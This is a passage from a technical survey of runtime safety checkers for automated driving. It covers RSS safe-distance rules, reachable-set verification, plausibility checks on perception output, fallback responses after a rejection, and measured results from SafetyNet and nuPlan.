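Comparing the stopping points is enough to rule out a collision while both vehicles are moving, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set $b_{\min}$ lower than $b_{\max}$. The vehicle ahead therefore loses speed faster than the car behind. Once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

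Suppose both vehicles are doing 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the car behind might accelerate at 2 m/s² and will brake at 4 m/s², and the vehicle ahead might brake at 8 m/s². The terms are then:

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at the original speed during the response | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Braking from 21 m/s to a stop | 21² ÷ (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
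| Minus the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| Smallest safe gap | | 40.4 m |

At 20 m/s, 40.4 m is a time gap of about 2 s. The acceleration adds more than the distance shown on its own line, because it also raises the speed from which the car has to brake. Without it, the total would be 35 m.

Under RSS, a gap below $d_{\min}$ is dangerous and requires a "proper response". During the response time, the car may do anything except accelerate harder than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not start. A checker can test a planned trajectory against these rules. If the gap in the example is 30 m, a plan to hold 20 m/s fails, and so does one that brakes at only 2 m/s².

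Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds in this way will not hit the vehicle ahead. The car starts in a safe situation. Before it can crash, the situation must become dangerous, and at that moment the gap is still just long enough for the proper response to work. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument then applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified the rules formally, with separate models for vehicles travelling in the same direction and vehicles approaching each other.

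The formula for approaching vehicles adds their stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. The vehicle on the wrong side of the road must brake harder than the one in its proper lane. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the one in its proper lane brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 6 m/s², they need 112 m between them.

RSS also keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic. The checker calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each other road user, then applies the strictest one. This works only because the rules never require the car to speed up. A rule that required it to accelerate away from someone approaching fast from behind could conflict with the need to brake for someone in front.

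### What the RSS parameters assume

The proof applies only if real vehicles stay within the assumed parameters. If the vehicle ahead brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the car may hit it even though it has followed every rule. A higher $b_{\max}$ protects against more drivers but lengthens the required gap. In the extreme case, where the vehicle ahead is assumed to stop instantly, the gap in the example grows from 40.4 m to 65.4 m. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the car would have to drop back each time.

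The gap is just as sensitive to the car's own parameters. With a response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s, it rises to 56.5 m. If the car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², it falls to 22 m. A developer can therefore shorten the gap by claiming that the car brakes harder, which is safe only if it can brake that hard in rain and with worn tyres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

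Autoware's *Rear Collision Checker* applies RSS to vehicles behind the car instead of ahead. Before the car merges into another lane, the checker tests whether a vehicle coming up from behind would have room to slow down. Autoware assumes that the other driver takes 1.2 s to respond and then brakes at only 2 m/s². Suppose the car merges at 10 m/s in front of a vehicle doing 15 m/s, and the car might brake at 4 m/s². Even if the other driver does not accelerate, the gap needs to be about 62 m. These cautious assumptions make sense because the car would be the one cutting in. For blind spots, where a cyclist might be alongside during a turn, Autoware uses time to collision instead.

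Unlike time to collision, RSS catches plans that are fine at the moment but leave no room for sudden braking. It normally takes the gap and the speed $v_f$ from the object list. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem, to be solved with redundant sensors and tests on recorded data. Their guarantee for the planner applies to decisions based on correct measurements.

### Checking against every legal motion

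RSS needs a separate formula for each kind of encounter, while online verification by reachable sets uses one general method. The checker calculates all the places each road user could reach over the next few seconds, then tests whether the car's trajectory stays clear of them. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014).

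Take a vehicle doing 12 m/s that can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². After time $t$, and as long as it hasn't stopped, it will have travelled between

$$12t - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 5t^2 \quad \text{and} \quad 12t + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 5t^2$$

metres. After 1 s, this is anywhere from 9.5 to 14.5 m, and after 2 s it is anywhere from 14 to 34 m. The range has grown from 5 m to 20 m in one second. The vehicle might also change lanes, which widens the set sideways. If the car had to avoid all of this space for the whole length of its plan, it could hardly move in traffic.

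Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich reduced the problem in two ways. First, they counted only legal motions. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines "legal safety" as the car never causing an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. The rules can shrink the sets considerably. For example, the checker can assume that a vehicle following in the same lane will keep its distance, so the car need not avoid a rear-end collision that would be the other driver's fault.

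Their other step was to avoid demanding that the whole plan be safe. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the procedure:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory, usually based on the most likely movements of others.
2. The checker calculates the space that each road user could legally occupy at each moment, allowing for measurement uncertainty.
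3. It finds the last moment on the trajectory at which the car could still escape, by braking or by swerving.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the occupied space and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If it succeeds, the car may follow the planner's trajectory up to that moment. If it fails, the car continues with the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe ending.

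The argument for safety is again an induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and afterwards it always has a verified plan to fall back on. The planner can be of any kind, since the car drives only the parts of its plan that the checker has verified.

If the checker considers swerving as well as braking, it can wait longer before it intervenes. Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s. It needs 32.6 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². Moving 3.5 m sideways into an empty lane, at a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², takes 1.24 s including the reaction time, so the car needs only 18.5 m. Pek and Althoff set these acceleration limits for their test car, although its recorded swerves stayed below 5 m/s².

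### What the tests of reachable sets showed

The Munich researchers ran 127 test drives with a BMW 7 Series without a collision. For some, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and wove from side to side, and they put a foam car in the BMW's path. In one run, the planner accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the foam car, and the checker's fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW directly in front of the obstacle. In another, a vehicle cut in 45 m ahead and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

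These drives show that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories and that the computer can calculate them in time. The calculation took 13 to 26 milliseconds in three of the published scenarios. The drives are much weaker evidence about perception. The vehicle that cut in existed only in the car's software, and although the sensors detected a foam pedestrian, the researchers simulated its movement. The checker therefore received essentially correct information about how other road users were moving.

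*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) uses three busier scenes recorded in traffic in the Munich area: a left turn across oncoming traffic, a lane change, and a pedestrian crossing the road while looking at his phone. Pek ran the left turn and the pedestrian scene with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users, and the simulated car stayed safe with each. At the left turn, the checker held the car back until a cyclist had passed, then let it turn ahead of the oncoming traffic. With the planner that ignored other road users, the checker intervened more often and the car braked at up to 6 m/s², but it stood still at the intersection for less than 2 s.

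The pedestrian scene shows the weakness of legal safety. The rules Pek used prohibit crossing in front of a passing car, so the checker would normally have left that movement out of the pedestrian's reachable set. Pek removed the rule for this pedestrian in advance and suggested that a separate prediction module could make such decisions. The scene therefore shows that the method can handle a jaywalker once the pedestrian has been identified as one.

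Removing the rule for everyone would be impractical. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s and stands 2 m from the car's path could reach it in 1 s, but a car at 15 m/s needs more than 2 s to stop. The car would therefore have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, since they may not. Their own guarantee has a similar limit, although it covers more kinds of movement and they state its assumptions more formally.

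They also measured how often the checker would interfere in ordinary driving. A person drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route near Munich, at about 23 minutes a drive, and the researchers afterwards ran the checker on the recordings. They published the results for the drive with the most interventions. The checker made 6,157 attempts to verify the driver's current action and failed in 101, or 1.64%. By their analysis, about 47 of these rejections were justified and 54 were false alarms:

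| Result | Cause | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Justified | The car's information about its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 |
| Justified | A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| False alarm | The checker had no right-of-way rules for the situation | 33 |
| False alarm | The software failed to find a fail-safe trajectory that existed | 14 |
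| False alarm | A vehicle ahead drove off the map into a parking area | 7 |

The last row shows how much the method depends on its map. Once the vehicle had left the mapped road, the checker could not apply any lane rules to it and assumed it might drive anywhere. Most of the false alarms were brief. The longest would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by about 30%. Passengers might well notice that, although Pek and Althoff think they would not notice immediately.

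The study counted false alarms but had no comparable count of misses. Pek explains that the method never accepts an unsafe situation "if the specification holds", so there should be no misses. This conclusion comes from the mathematics rather than the drives, and it depends on conditions that the drives did not test. The main condition, which Pek and Althoff state as an assumption, is that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

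Wang and Althoff built on this work by applying reachable sets to a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). The *Trajectory Supervisor Module Documentation* describes an open-source checker that also builds on it by combining RSS with rule-based reachable sets, so either method can reject a plan the other accepts. This helps if one method has a badly chosen limit or lacks a rule, but much less if both use the same object list. If a pedestrian is missing from that list, RSS calculates no distance to them and the other method calculates no reachable set, so both accept a trajectory that would hit the pedestrian.

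## Checks on what the car believes it sees

A checker can also test the object list before the planner uses it. While driving, the car has no correct list to compare it with, so engineers write rules about what cannot happen in real traffic. For example, a pedestrian cannot be 4 m long, and a van cannot vanish for a tenth of a second and come back.

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposed many of these rules. A model assertion is a short function that takes a network's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an error appears to be. A score of zero is an abstention, so it does not mean that the output is right.

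### Size and speed for each class

The simplest rules set limits for each class of road user. A checker might accept pedestrians up to 2 m long moving at up to 10 m/s, and cars up to 6 m long moving at up to 70 m/s. If the network labels a car on a fast road as a pedestrian, the object breaks both pedestrian limits. A cyclist moving at 5 m/s but labelled as a pedestrian would pass, because people can run that fast. In the running example, these limits would miss the speed error, because the true 12 m/s and the false 20 m/s are both ordinary speeds for a car.

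Engineers can also learn the limits from data. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, built a system called Fixy that estimates from labelled recordings how common each box volume and speed is for each class. It then scores a new object by averaging the logarithms of these values. In their example, a network detects a truck in two successive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 m³ and a speed of 2 m/s. If the values for these are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is

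$$\frac{\ln 0.37 + \ln 0.39 + \ln 0.21}{3} \approx -1.17$$

A lower score means a more unusual object. Fixy ranks objects by score for a person to inspect, so nobody has to choose a cut-off, but a checker in a car would need one. Unusual objects are also not always errors. A lorry with an oversized load would get a low score even if the network had measured it accurately.

### Changes between lists

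Other rules compare successive lists. If the reported speed of the vehicle ahead falls from 20 to 12 m/s in 0.1 s, the implied deceleration is 80 m/s², about ten times what a car can achieve. A limit on acceleration would reject the new value, but the violation shows only that at least one of the two lists is wrong. If the 20 m/s was the error and the new value is a correction, the rule rejects the right value. The rule also misses gradual errors. If the reported speed drifts from 12 to 20 m/s over 2 s, it changes by only 0.4 m/s between lists, a believable acceleration of 4 m/s².

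A checker can also compare an object's reported speed with how its position changes. If the car and the vehicle ahead are both listed as doing 20 m/s, but the reported gap between them shrinks by 8 m in a second, the speeds and positions are inconsistent. Small position errors distort a speed calculated over 0.1 s, so the rule needs lists covering about a second, during which the car travels 20 m.

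Persistence rules require objects to stay in the list of detected objects and keep their class. Kang and colleagues let developers set a time $T$ within which an object may appear or disappear once, but not appear, disappear and appear again. The same kind of rule can flag an object whose class switches from cyclist to pedestrian and back.

This rule can detect a flicker only when the object returns. If the vehicle ahead is missing from the list for 0.3 s, the car drives 6 m before the checker can detect the error. A stricter rule could reject the list as soon as the vehicle disappeared, but it would also reject correct lists whenever a bus drove between the two vehicles and blocked the view.

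### Agreement between camera, lidar and radar

Kang and colleagues' "agree" rule uses two networks, one for camera images and one for lidar. It projects each 3D box from the lidar network onto the camera image and checks whether it overlaps a box from the camera network. In a simple camera model, an object of width $w$ at distance $z$ has a width in pixels of

$$\frac{f\,w}{z}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000, a car 1.8 m wide at 30 m is 60 pixels wide in the image. So is an object 3.6 m wide at 60 m. Overlapping boxes are therefore good evidence that something is in that direction, but weak evidence of how far away it is.

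The sample code in the paper counts lidar boxes without a matching camera box, but not the reverse, so a pedestrian whom only the camera network detects would not trigger the check.

Radar can be used to check speed because it directly measures how fast the distance to an object is changing. In the running example, the radar should measure a closing speed of 8 m/s, while the list implies zero. A rule that allows a difference of 2 m/s would reject the list. The comparison is less useful for crossing traffic, since radar measures only motion towards or away from it. The comparison is also weaker evidence if the tracker has already used the same radar measurement to calculate the speed.

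When two sensors disagree, the checker has to determine which one to trust. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) separates detecting a fault from identifying its source, and gives algorithms for both that use a graph of the diagnostic information. With three sensors, the simplest approach is a majority vote. If lidar and radar agree and the camera does not, the camera is probably wrong. The vote fails if two sensors share a weakness, as camera and lidar do in thick fog.

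### How often the alarms were right

Kang and colleagues tested three of their rules on video of a street at night, using a detector trained on still images. They tested the agree rule on nuScenes, a public set of camera and lidar recordings from cars. For each rule, they picked 50 flagged outputs at random and checked them by hand.

| Rule | What triggers it | Flagged outputs that were real detection errors |
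|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle disappears and quickly returns | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle is detected only very briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Lidar and camera boxes do not match | 98% |

The other flicker and appear alarms came from mistakes in matching objects between frames, so they also pointed to a fault, though not in the detector. These are excellent results for rules that each took at most 60 lines of code, but the samples are small. Even 50 correct alarms out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate of about 6%.

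The network was also highly confident in some of the errors. For each rule on the street video, Kang and colleagues looked at the ten errors with the highest confidence. Some ranked around the 94th percentile for confidence among all the detector's boxes. A monitor that flags only uncertain detections would have missed them.

These percentages measure how often the alarms were correct, so a rule could score 100% and still miss most errors. Kang and colleagues also worked from recordings and had not thoroughly tested the rules in real-time systems.

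### Logics for lists of objects

The temporal logic used for driving rules works well for a fixed set of quantities, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead. An object list may hold three objects at one moment and thirty the next. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which dates from 2018, lets engineers write rules about every object in a frame and refer back to the same object at an earlier time. A rule that objects must keep their class has this meaning:

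$$\forall t\ \ \forall i \in O_t\ \ \forall t' > t:\quad i \in O_{t'} \Rightarrow C_{t'}(i) = C_t(i)$$

Here $O_t$ is the set of objects in the frame at time $t$, and $C_t(i)$ is the class of object $i$ at that time. An object that is still present at a later time must have the same class.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extended this to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which can also express how regions overlap. The paper's rules include "every 3D box contains at least one lidar point" and "objects do not jump across the image between frames". Under another rule, an object that leaves the image on the right and returns within a second must return from the right.

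They applied the logic to six frames from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. The frames cover 0.2 s. Their data for one object are:

| Time | Class | Confidence | Box width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Cyclist | 0.75 | 211 pixels |
| 0.04 s | Cyclist | 0.57 | 206 pixels |
| 0.08 s | Pedestrian | 0.65 | 213 pixels |
| 0.12 s | Cyclist | 0.59 | 212 pixels |
| 0.16 s | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 107 pixels |
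| 0.20 s | Cyclist | 0.62 | 189 pixels |

The object breaks the class rule at 0.08 s. The box barely changes, so the detector has probably relabeled the same cyclist. At 0.16 s, the box is half as wide and closely matches one that had a different identity in the previous frame. This looks like a mistake in matching that moved the cyclist's identity to a box around the rider alone. Any rule that follows an object over time depends on this matching. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that where identities are unreliable, a rule can check for an overlapping box of the same class instead.

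Their software checks recordings after the drive. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor that receives one frame at a time. It stores only as many frames as the rule needs, tries the rule on the objects in them and reports whether it holds. One of their rules requires each object's box $B_t$ to overlap its previous box by at least 30%:

$$\frac{\text{area}(B_t \cap B_{t-1})}{\text{area}(B_t)} \geq 0.3$$

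This gives 100% for the cyclist's box at 0.16 s, because the narrow box lies entirely inside the wide one. So the overlap rule would accept a change that the class rule rejects.

Their other rule requires any object detected away from the edges of the image with a confidence above 0.8 to have been detected in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. This catches detections that come and go. It would also flag a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van if the network detects them immediately, even though the car should act on that detection.

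In a driving simulator, the monitor took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and at most 0.63 milliseconds with ten. Computing time grows quickly if a rule compares several objects at once. With 50 objects, a rule about pairs must check 2,500 combinations, and a rule about triples must check 125,000. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured computing time but not how many perception errors the rules caught.

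### Sixty rules on a small computer

In *SENTIL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) tested whether inexpensive hardware in a real car could keep up with many rules at once. They put a Raspberry Pi 4 computer (about $55) in the boot of an automated vehicle and ran 60 temporal-logic rules on it during a two-hour, 87 km drive. Data arrived 85 times a second, which left 11.76 milliseconds for each round of checks. The slowest of the 612,000 rounds took 11.09 milliseconds, so the computer never missed a deadline.

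That left little time for more rules at this rate. At ten object lists a second, however, the same computer would have 100 milliseconds per round, enough for roughly 500 rules of similar complexity. Rules that compare every pair of objects could take much longer. Most of the rules that Quansah and Bonnah describe concern the vehicle's behaviour, such as lane keeping and following distance, but some test the confidence of the combined sensor data.

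The monitor recorded 23 violations during the drive. Three occurred in dense, merging traffic, when the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below the required level. To estimate such probabilities, SENTIL generates many possible true values around each sensor reading and tests the rule on all of them. It learns how widely to spread these values from earlier readings for which the truth was known. If speed readings in those data were usually within 1 m/s of the truth, SENTIL would rarely generate 12 m/s as a possible true value for a reading of 20 m/s.

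### Systems without an object list

Some learned systems turn camera images into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise what an image contains. They choose an action directly from these embeddings and never produce an object list. Engineers could add a separate detector to produce one just for the checker, but that detector could make its own mistakes.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write rules about the embeddings instead. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the monitor measures how far the current embedding $z_t$ is from the nearest reference embedding $z_g$. The situation counts as present if

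$$\min_{g}\, d(z_t, z_g) \leq \epsilon$$

In one example, the rule is that a robot's gripper must not be holding an object, and the reference images show an empty gripper. The distance rises over four steps, from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor reports a violation at the fourth step, when the gripper has closed on the object and the distance exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.409.

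Kapoor and colleagues set the thresholds using data with known answers. Their method gives a statistical guarantee if new images come from the same distribution as those data. They found good agreement with the true state in robot tasks, mainly handling objects, but did not test cars. Driving may be harder because a small change in the image can matter a lot. If the network gives almost the same embedding to an empty road and a road with a distant pedestrian, no threshold can separate the two.

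### Predicting the radar echo

A more demanding check calculates what the sensor should have measured if the network's answer were right. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) applies this method to a vehicle's heading, the direction it points. If the estimated heading of a vehicle travelling at 12 m/s is wrong by 5°, prediction software that relies on it will place the vehicle about 2 m too far to one side after 2 s.

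The method works on a single radar measurement:

1. A network estimates the vehicle's position, length, width and heading.
2. A physical model works out which sides of this box face the radar. It divides the edges into 10 cm squares and calculates how many radar points each should return and how strong they should be. Wheels should return extra points, because parts of a rolling tyre move at different speeds and the radar can tell them apart.
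3. The software sorts the actual radar points into the same squares.
4. It measures the difference between the expected and actual patterns for three features: the location, number and strength of the points.
5. It repeats the comparison with the box turned by every whole number of degrees from −10° to +10°, then chooses the rotation with the best match.

The measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the model expects half the points in square 1 and half in square 2, but the radar finds half in square 2 and half in square 3. Moving every point by one square makes the patterns match, so the distance is one square. For each measurement, the software scales the distances for each feature to between 0 and 1 and adds them:

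$$S(\theta) = \tilde W_{\text{location}}(\theta) + \tilde W_{\text{number}}(\theta) + \tilde W_{\text{strength}}(\theta)$$

The rotation $\theta$ with the lowest $S$ becomes the correction. In one published example, the network's own heading scored about 1.7 out of 3, and the best match was at a rotation of 6°.

Engert and colleagues recorded one test car driving set paths in an indoor hall, past a stationary radar with a range of 25 m. They trained the network and tuned the physical model on 7,324 measurements, then tested the combination on 1,192 others.

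| Heading error | Network alone | With the physical model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Share below 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Share of 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| 95th percentile | 11.16° | 9.37° |

The method removed about a third of the large errors without changing the network, but it is less reliable for small ones. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true headings from the tuning data, it changed them by 3.35° on average, about the same as the network's average error in the test. The results may not hold for other vehicles, a moving radar or a busy street.

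The published version corrects headings rather than rejecting them. Because it rescales the distances for every measurement, it always finds a best rotation, even if none of the 21 fits well. A boundary check would need a different criterion, such as rejecting any box whose best rotation is more than 5°. The method also does not test the network's speed estimate, and it has nothing to compare if the network has missed the vehicle.

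### Mistakes that stay consistent

Rules can detect flicker, sudden jumps, impossible sizes and contradictions between sensors. Kang and colleagues' work on Fixy shows some of the errors that such rules miss. In five scenes from a public set of recordings by the ride-hailing company Lyft, the researchers excluded every error that the flicker, appear and multibox rules had found. Fixy then ranked the remaining detections by how unusual they were, and 82% of its top ten were real errors. Many of these errors appeared in every frame, so they had not triggered the flicker rule, and the network's confidence in them was as high as 95%. Fixy found them because their size or movement was unusual.

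Errors are harder to catch when the object looks normal in every list. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues had people label 1,000 frames of the street video, then checked whether each vehicle kept the same label across frames. Of the 469 labels, 32 gave the wrong class, and the rule caught only 4 of those. This kind of rule misses a wrong label if the vehicle has that label in every frame or appears in only one labelled frame.

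The same applies to a cyclist the network always classifies as a pedestrian, as long as the size and speed fit both classes. A pedestrian it never detects has no entry to check, so only another sensor could reveal the error. In the running example, suppose the list gives the vehicle ahead a speed of 20 m/s and a constant gap, although the real gap is shrinking by 8 m every second. The vehicle has a normal size and speed, appears in every list and lines up with its box in the camera image. The checker will accept the list unless it has a separate measurement of distance or closing speed.

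## What happens after a rejection, and how much the layer helps

When a checker rejects an output, the car is still moving and needs another command within a fraction of a second. The choice of this fallback matters as much as the check, because a bad one can cause a crash.

### Four ways to respond

The smallest change is to clip the value, which means replacing it with the nearest one that the rules allow. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a guard that clips the commands of a learned driving system. It puts throttle and brake on a single scale, from 1 for full throttle to −1 for full brake, and several rules set upper limits on that scale. If the network outputs 0.6 and two rules set limits of 0.3 and −0.2, the guard sends −0.2, which is light braking. Written for throttle, brake and steering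 together, the guard sends

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in C} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$$

where $x_0$ is the network's command and $C$ is the set of commands that satisfy every rule.

Clipping keeps as much of the original command as possible, but the result may be a manoeuvre that nobody planned. Suppose the planner steers into a bend with a radius of 50 m at 15 m/s, and a rule limits sideways acceleration to 4 m/s². Clipping the steering would widen the turn to a radius of 56 m, the tightest allowed at that speed, and after 30 m the car would be about 1 m outside its planned path. Slowing to 14 m/s before the bend would have kept it on the path.

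Another option is to continue with the last plan that passed. This works well for a brief fault, such as one missing trajectory, because each plan covers several seconds, but the danger grows as the plan gets older. Suppose the checker accepts a plan to hold 20 m/s behind a vehicle moving at the same speed, and that vehicle then brakes at 8 m/s². The gap shrinks by 4 m after one second and by 16 m after two. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, therefore propose a timer that raises an alarm if no valid trajectory arrives within a set time. They cite a safety benchmark that allows automated vehicles at most 0.1 s to respond, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 s for people. Their checker needed about 1.1 ms per trajectory on a small car-grade processor, but they had not yet built the fallback that the alarm should trigger.

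The checker can also switch to a different trajectory that passes the checks. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024) tested this in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, using a simulation where they deliberately made the conditions for changing lanes too loose. Without the check, the car pulled out in front of a fast vehicle and collided with it 3.4 s later. With the check, it stayed in its lane until the vehicle had passed. However, the replacement trajectory can still be unsafe if the object list used to choose it is inaccurate.

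In Spieker and colleagues' scheme, the car first tries another manoeuvre, then the rest of its last plan, then a fail-safe trajectory prepared in advance, and finally an emergency stop. Only the emergency stop skips verification, because the car must have something left to do when everything else has failed. The stop has to be simple enough to work without any knowledge of the scene, so it can't take account of a lorry close behind.

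Suppose the car brakes from 20 m/s, and a driver behind it at the same speed takes 1.2 s to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, the driver needs a gap of about 9 m if the car brakes at 4 m/s², and about 32 m if it brakes at 8 m/s². A false alarm that triggers a full emergency stop could therefore cause a crash even when the road ahead is clear.

### What SafetyNet measured

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) contains the clearest early measurement of how much a fallback layer helps a learned planner. The team worked at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, and trained a neural network to imitate 300 hours of human driving. The network takes in the object list, a detailed map, traffic light states and the route, and outputs a trajectory.

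Like the trajectory checkers described earlier, the layer tests each trajectory the network proposes against physical limits, traffic rules and the predicted positions of other road users. If it rejects one, it generates trajectories that follow the lane while holding a speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and, of the rest, uses the one closest to the network's original trajectory.

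For the test, Vitelli and colleagues used another 80 hours of recordings, cut into 25-second scenes. The planner drove through each scene in a simulator. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could adjust their speed to avoid a collision.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With the fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
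| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The 95% reduction is large partly because the planner performed poorly on its own. It had a collision about every 11 miles, often because it cut corners or treated a bus as if it were the size of a car. With the layer, it still had one about every 217 miles. These figures are not directly comparable with crash statistics, because Vitelli and colleagues also counted coming within 5 cm of a road boundary as a collision.

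Without the layer, collisions fell only slowly as the planner was trained on more data. With it, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of data, which suggests that most of the safety came from the rules and the hand-written fallback trajectories. However, the layer also led to passive driving, defined as falling behind the recorded car while travelling more than 5 m/s slower than it.

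Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The test showed that the system could handle merging, parked cars and pedestrians, but it was too short to confirm the collision rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles, because a car with that rate would have a roughly even chance of driving 150 miles without a collision.

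They also show a simulated case in which the layer failed. The layer had accepted a trajectory that brought the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not keep a comfortable distance from it. No rule limited how close the car could drive to the line, and the layer did not fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers. The Munich method of reachable sets addresses this weakness by accepting a plan only if the car would still have a safe maneuver available afterwards, whatever other road users legally do.

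### Errors the simulation could not contain

Vitelli and colleagues built their test scenes from recorded perception output, which the simulation treated as correct. If perception had missed a pedestrian during the recording, the pedestrian was also missing from the simulation. If it had given the vehicle ahead a speed of 20 m/s instead of 12 m/s, the simulated vehicle had the same wrong speed. The planner, the checker and the program that counted collisions all relied on this data.

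The 95% therefore measures how well the layer corrects a planner's mistakes when the object list is right. It provides no evidence about in-range perception errors, because the simulation could not record the resulting crashes.

A simulator that generates its own sensor data can include such crashes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) used the CARLA simulator and the Fail2Drive benchmark, which has 200 short routes containing rare hazards. Adding a rule-based check to a learned planner reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. Also improving the checker's perception, by comparing camera with lidar and having a vision-language model review the scene, reduced collisions to 0.050. Perception errors therefore probably contributed to about half of the collisions that remained after adding the rules.

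### Planners with and without rules on nuPlan

Most later comparisons use nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded city driving. It scores planners from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. Planners receive data about the objects around the car as input, so nuPlan, like SafetyNet's simulation, tests planning but not perception.

The rules in these comparisons rank plans as well as accept or reject them. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) is a learned planner that outputs several candidate trajectories. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) explains that PLUTO's post-processing simulates the car following each trajectory and scores the results for comfort, traffic rules and time to collision. It then combines these scores with the network's confidence to choose a trajectory. Part of any improvement may therefore come from choosing better among acceptable plans.

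*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), which introduced the Diffusion Planner that Autoware now uses, reports results with and without such rules. In these tests, other vehicles followed their recorded paths:

| Planner | Without rules | With rules | Gain | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer | 13.32 | 79.94 | 66.6 | 77% |
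| PLUTO | 88.89 | 92.88 | 4.0 | 36% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 94.26 | 4.4 | 43% |

The recorded human drivers scored 93.53, which the Diffusion Planner beat only with the rules. But a planner can score nearly as high without learning. PDM-Closed, which has no learned parts, scored 92.84. A simple hand-written planner in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) scored 90.0, about the same as the Diffusion Planner without rules.

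The pattern is even clearer when the simulated vehicles react to the car. *RAD-LAD* (2026) lists three learned planners with scores of 78.40, 82.80 and 83.31. With rules added, all three score between 92.35 and 92.90, while PDM-Closed scores 92.12 on its own. Adding the rules removes nearly all the difference between their scores, which suggests that the combined scores mainly reflect the quality of the rules. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves such combinations out of its comparison because it aims to measure what the network has learned.

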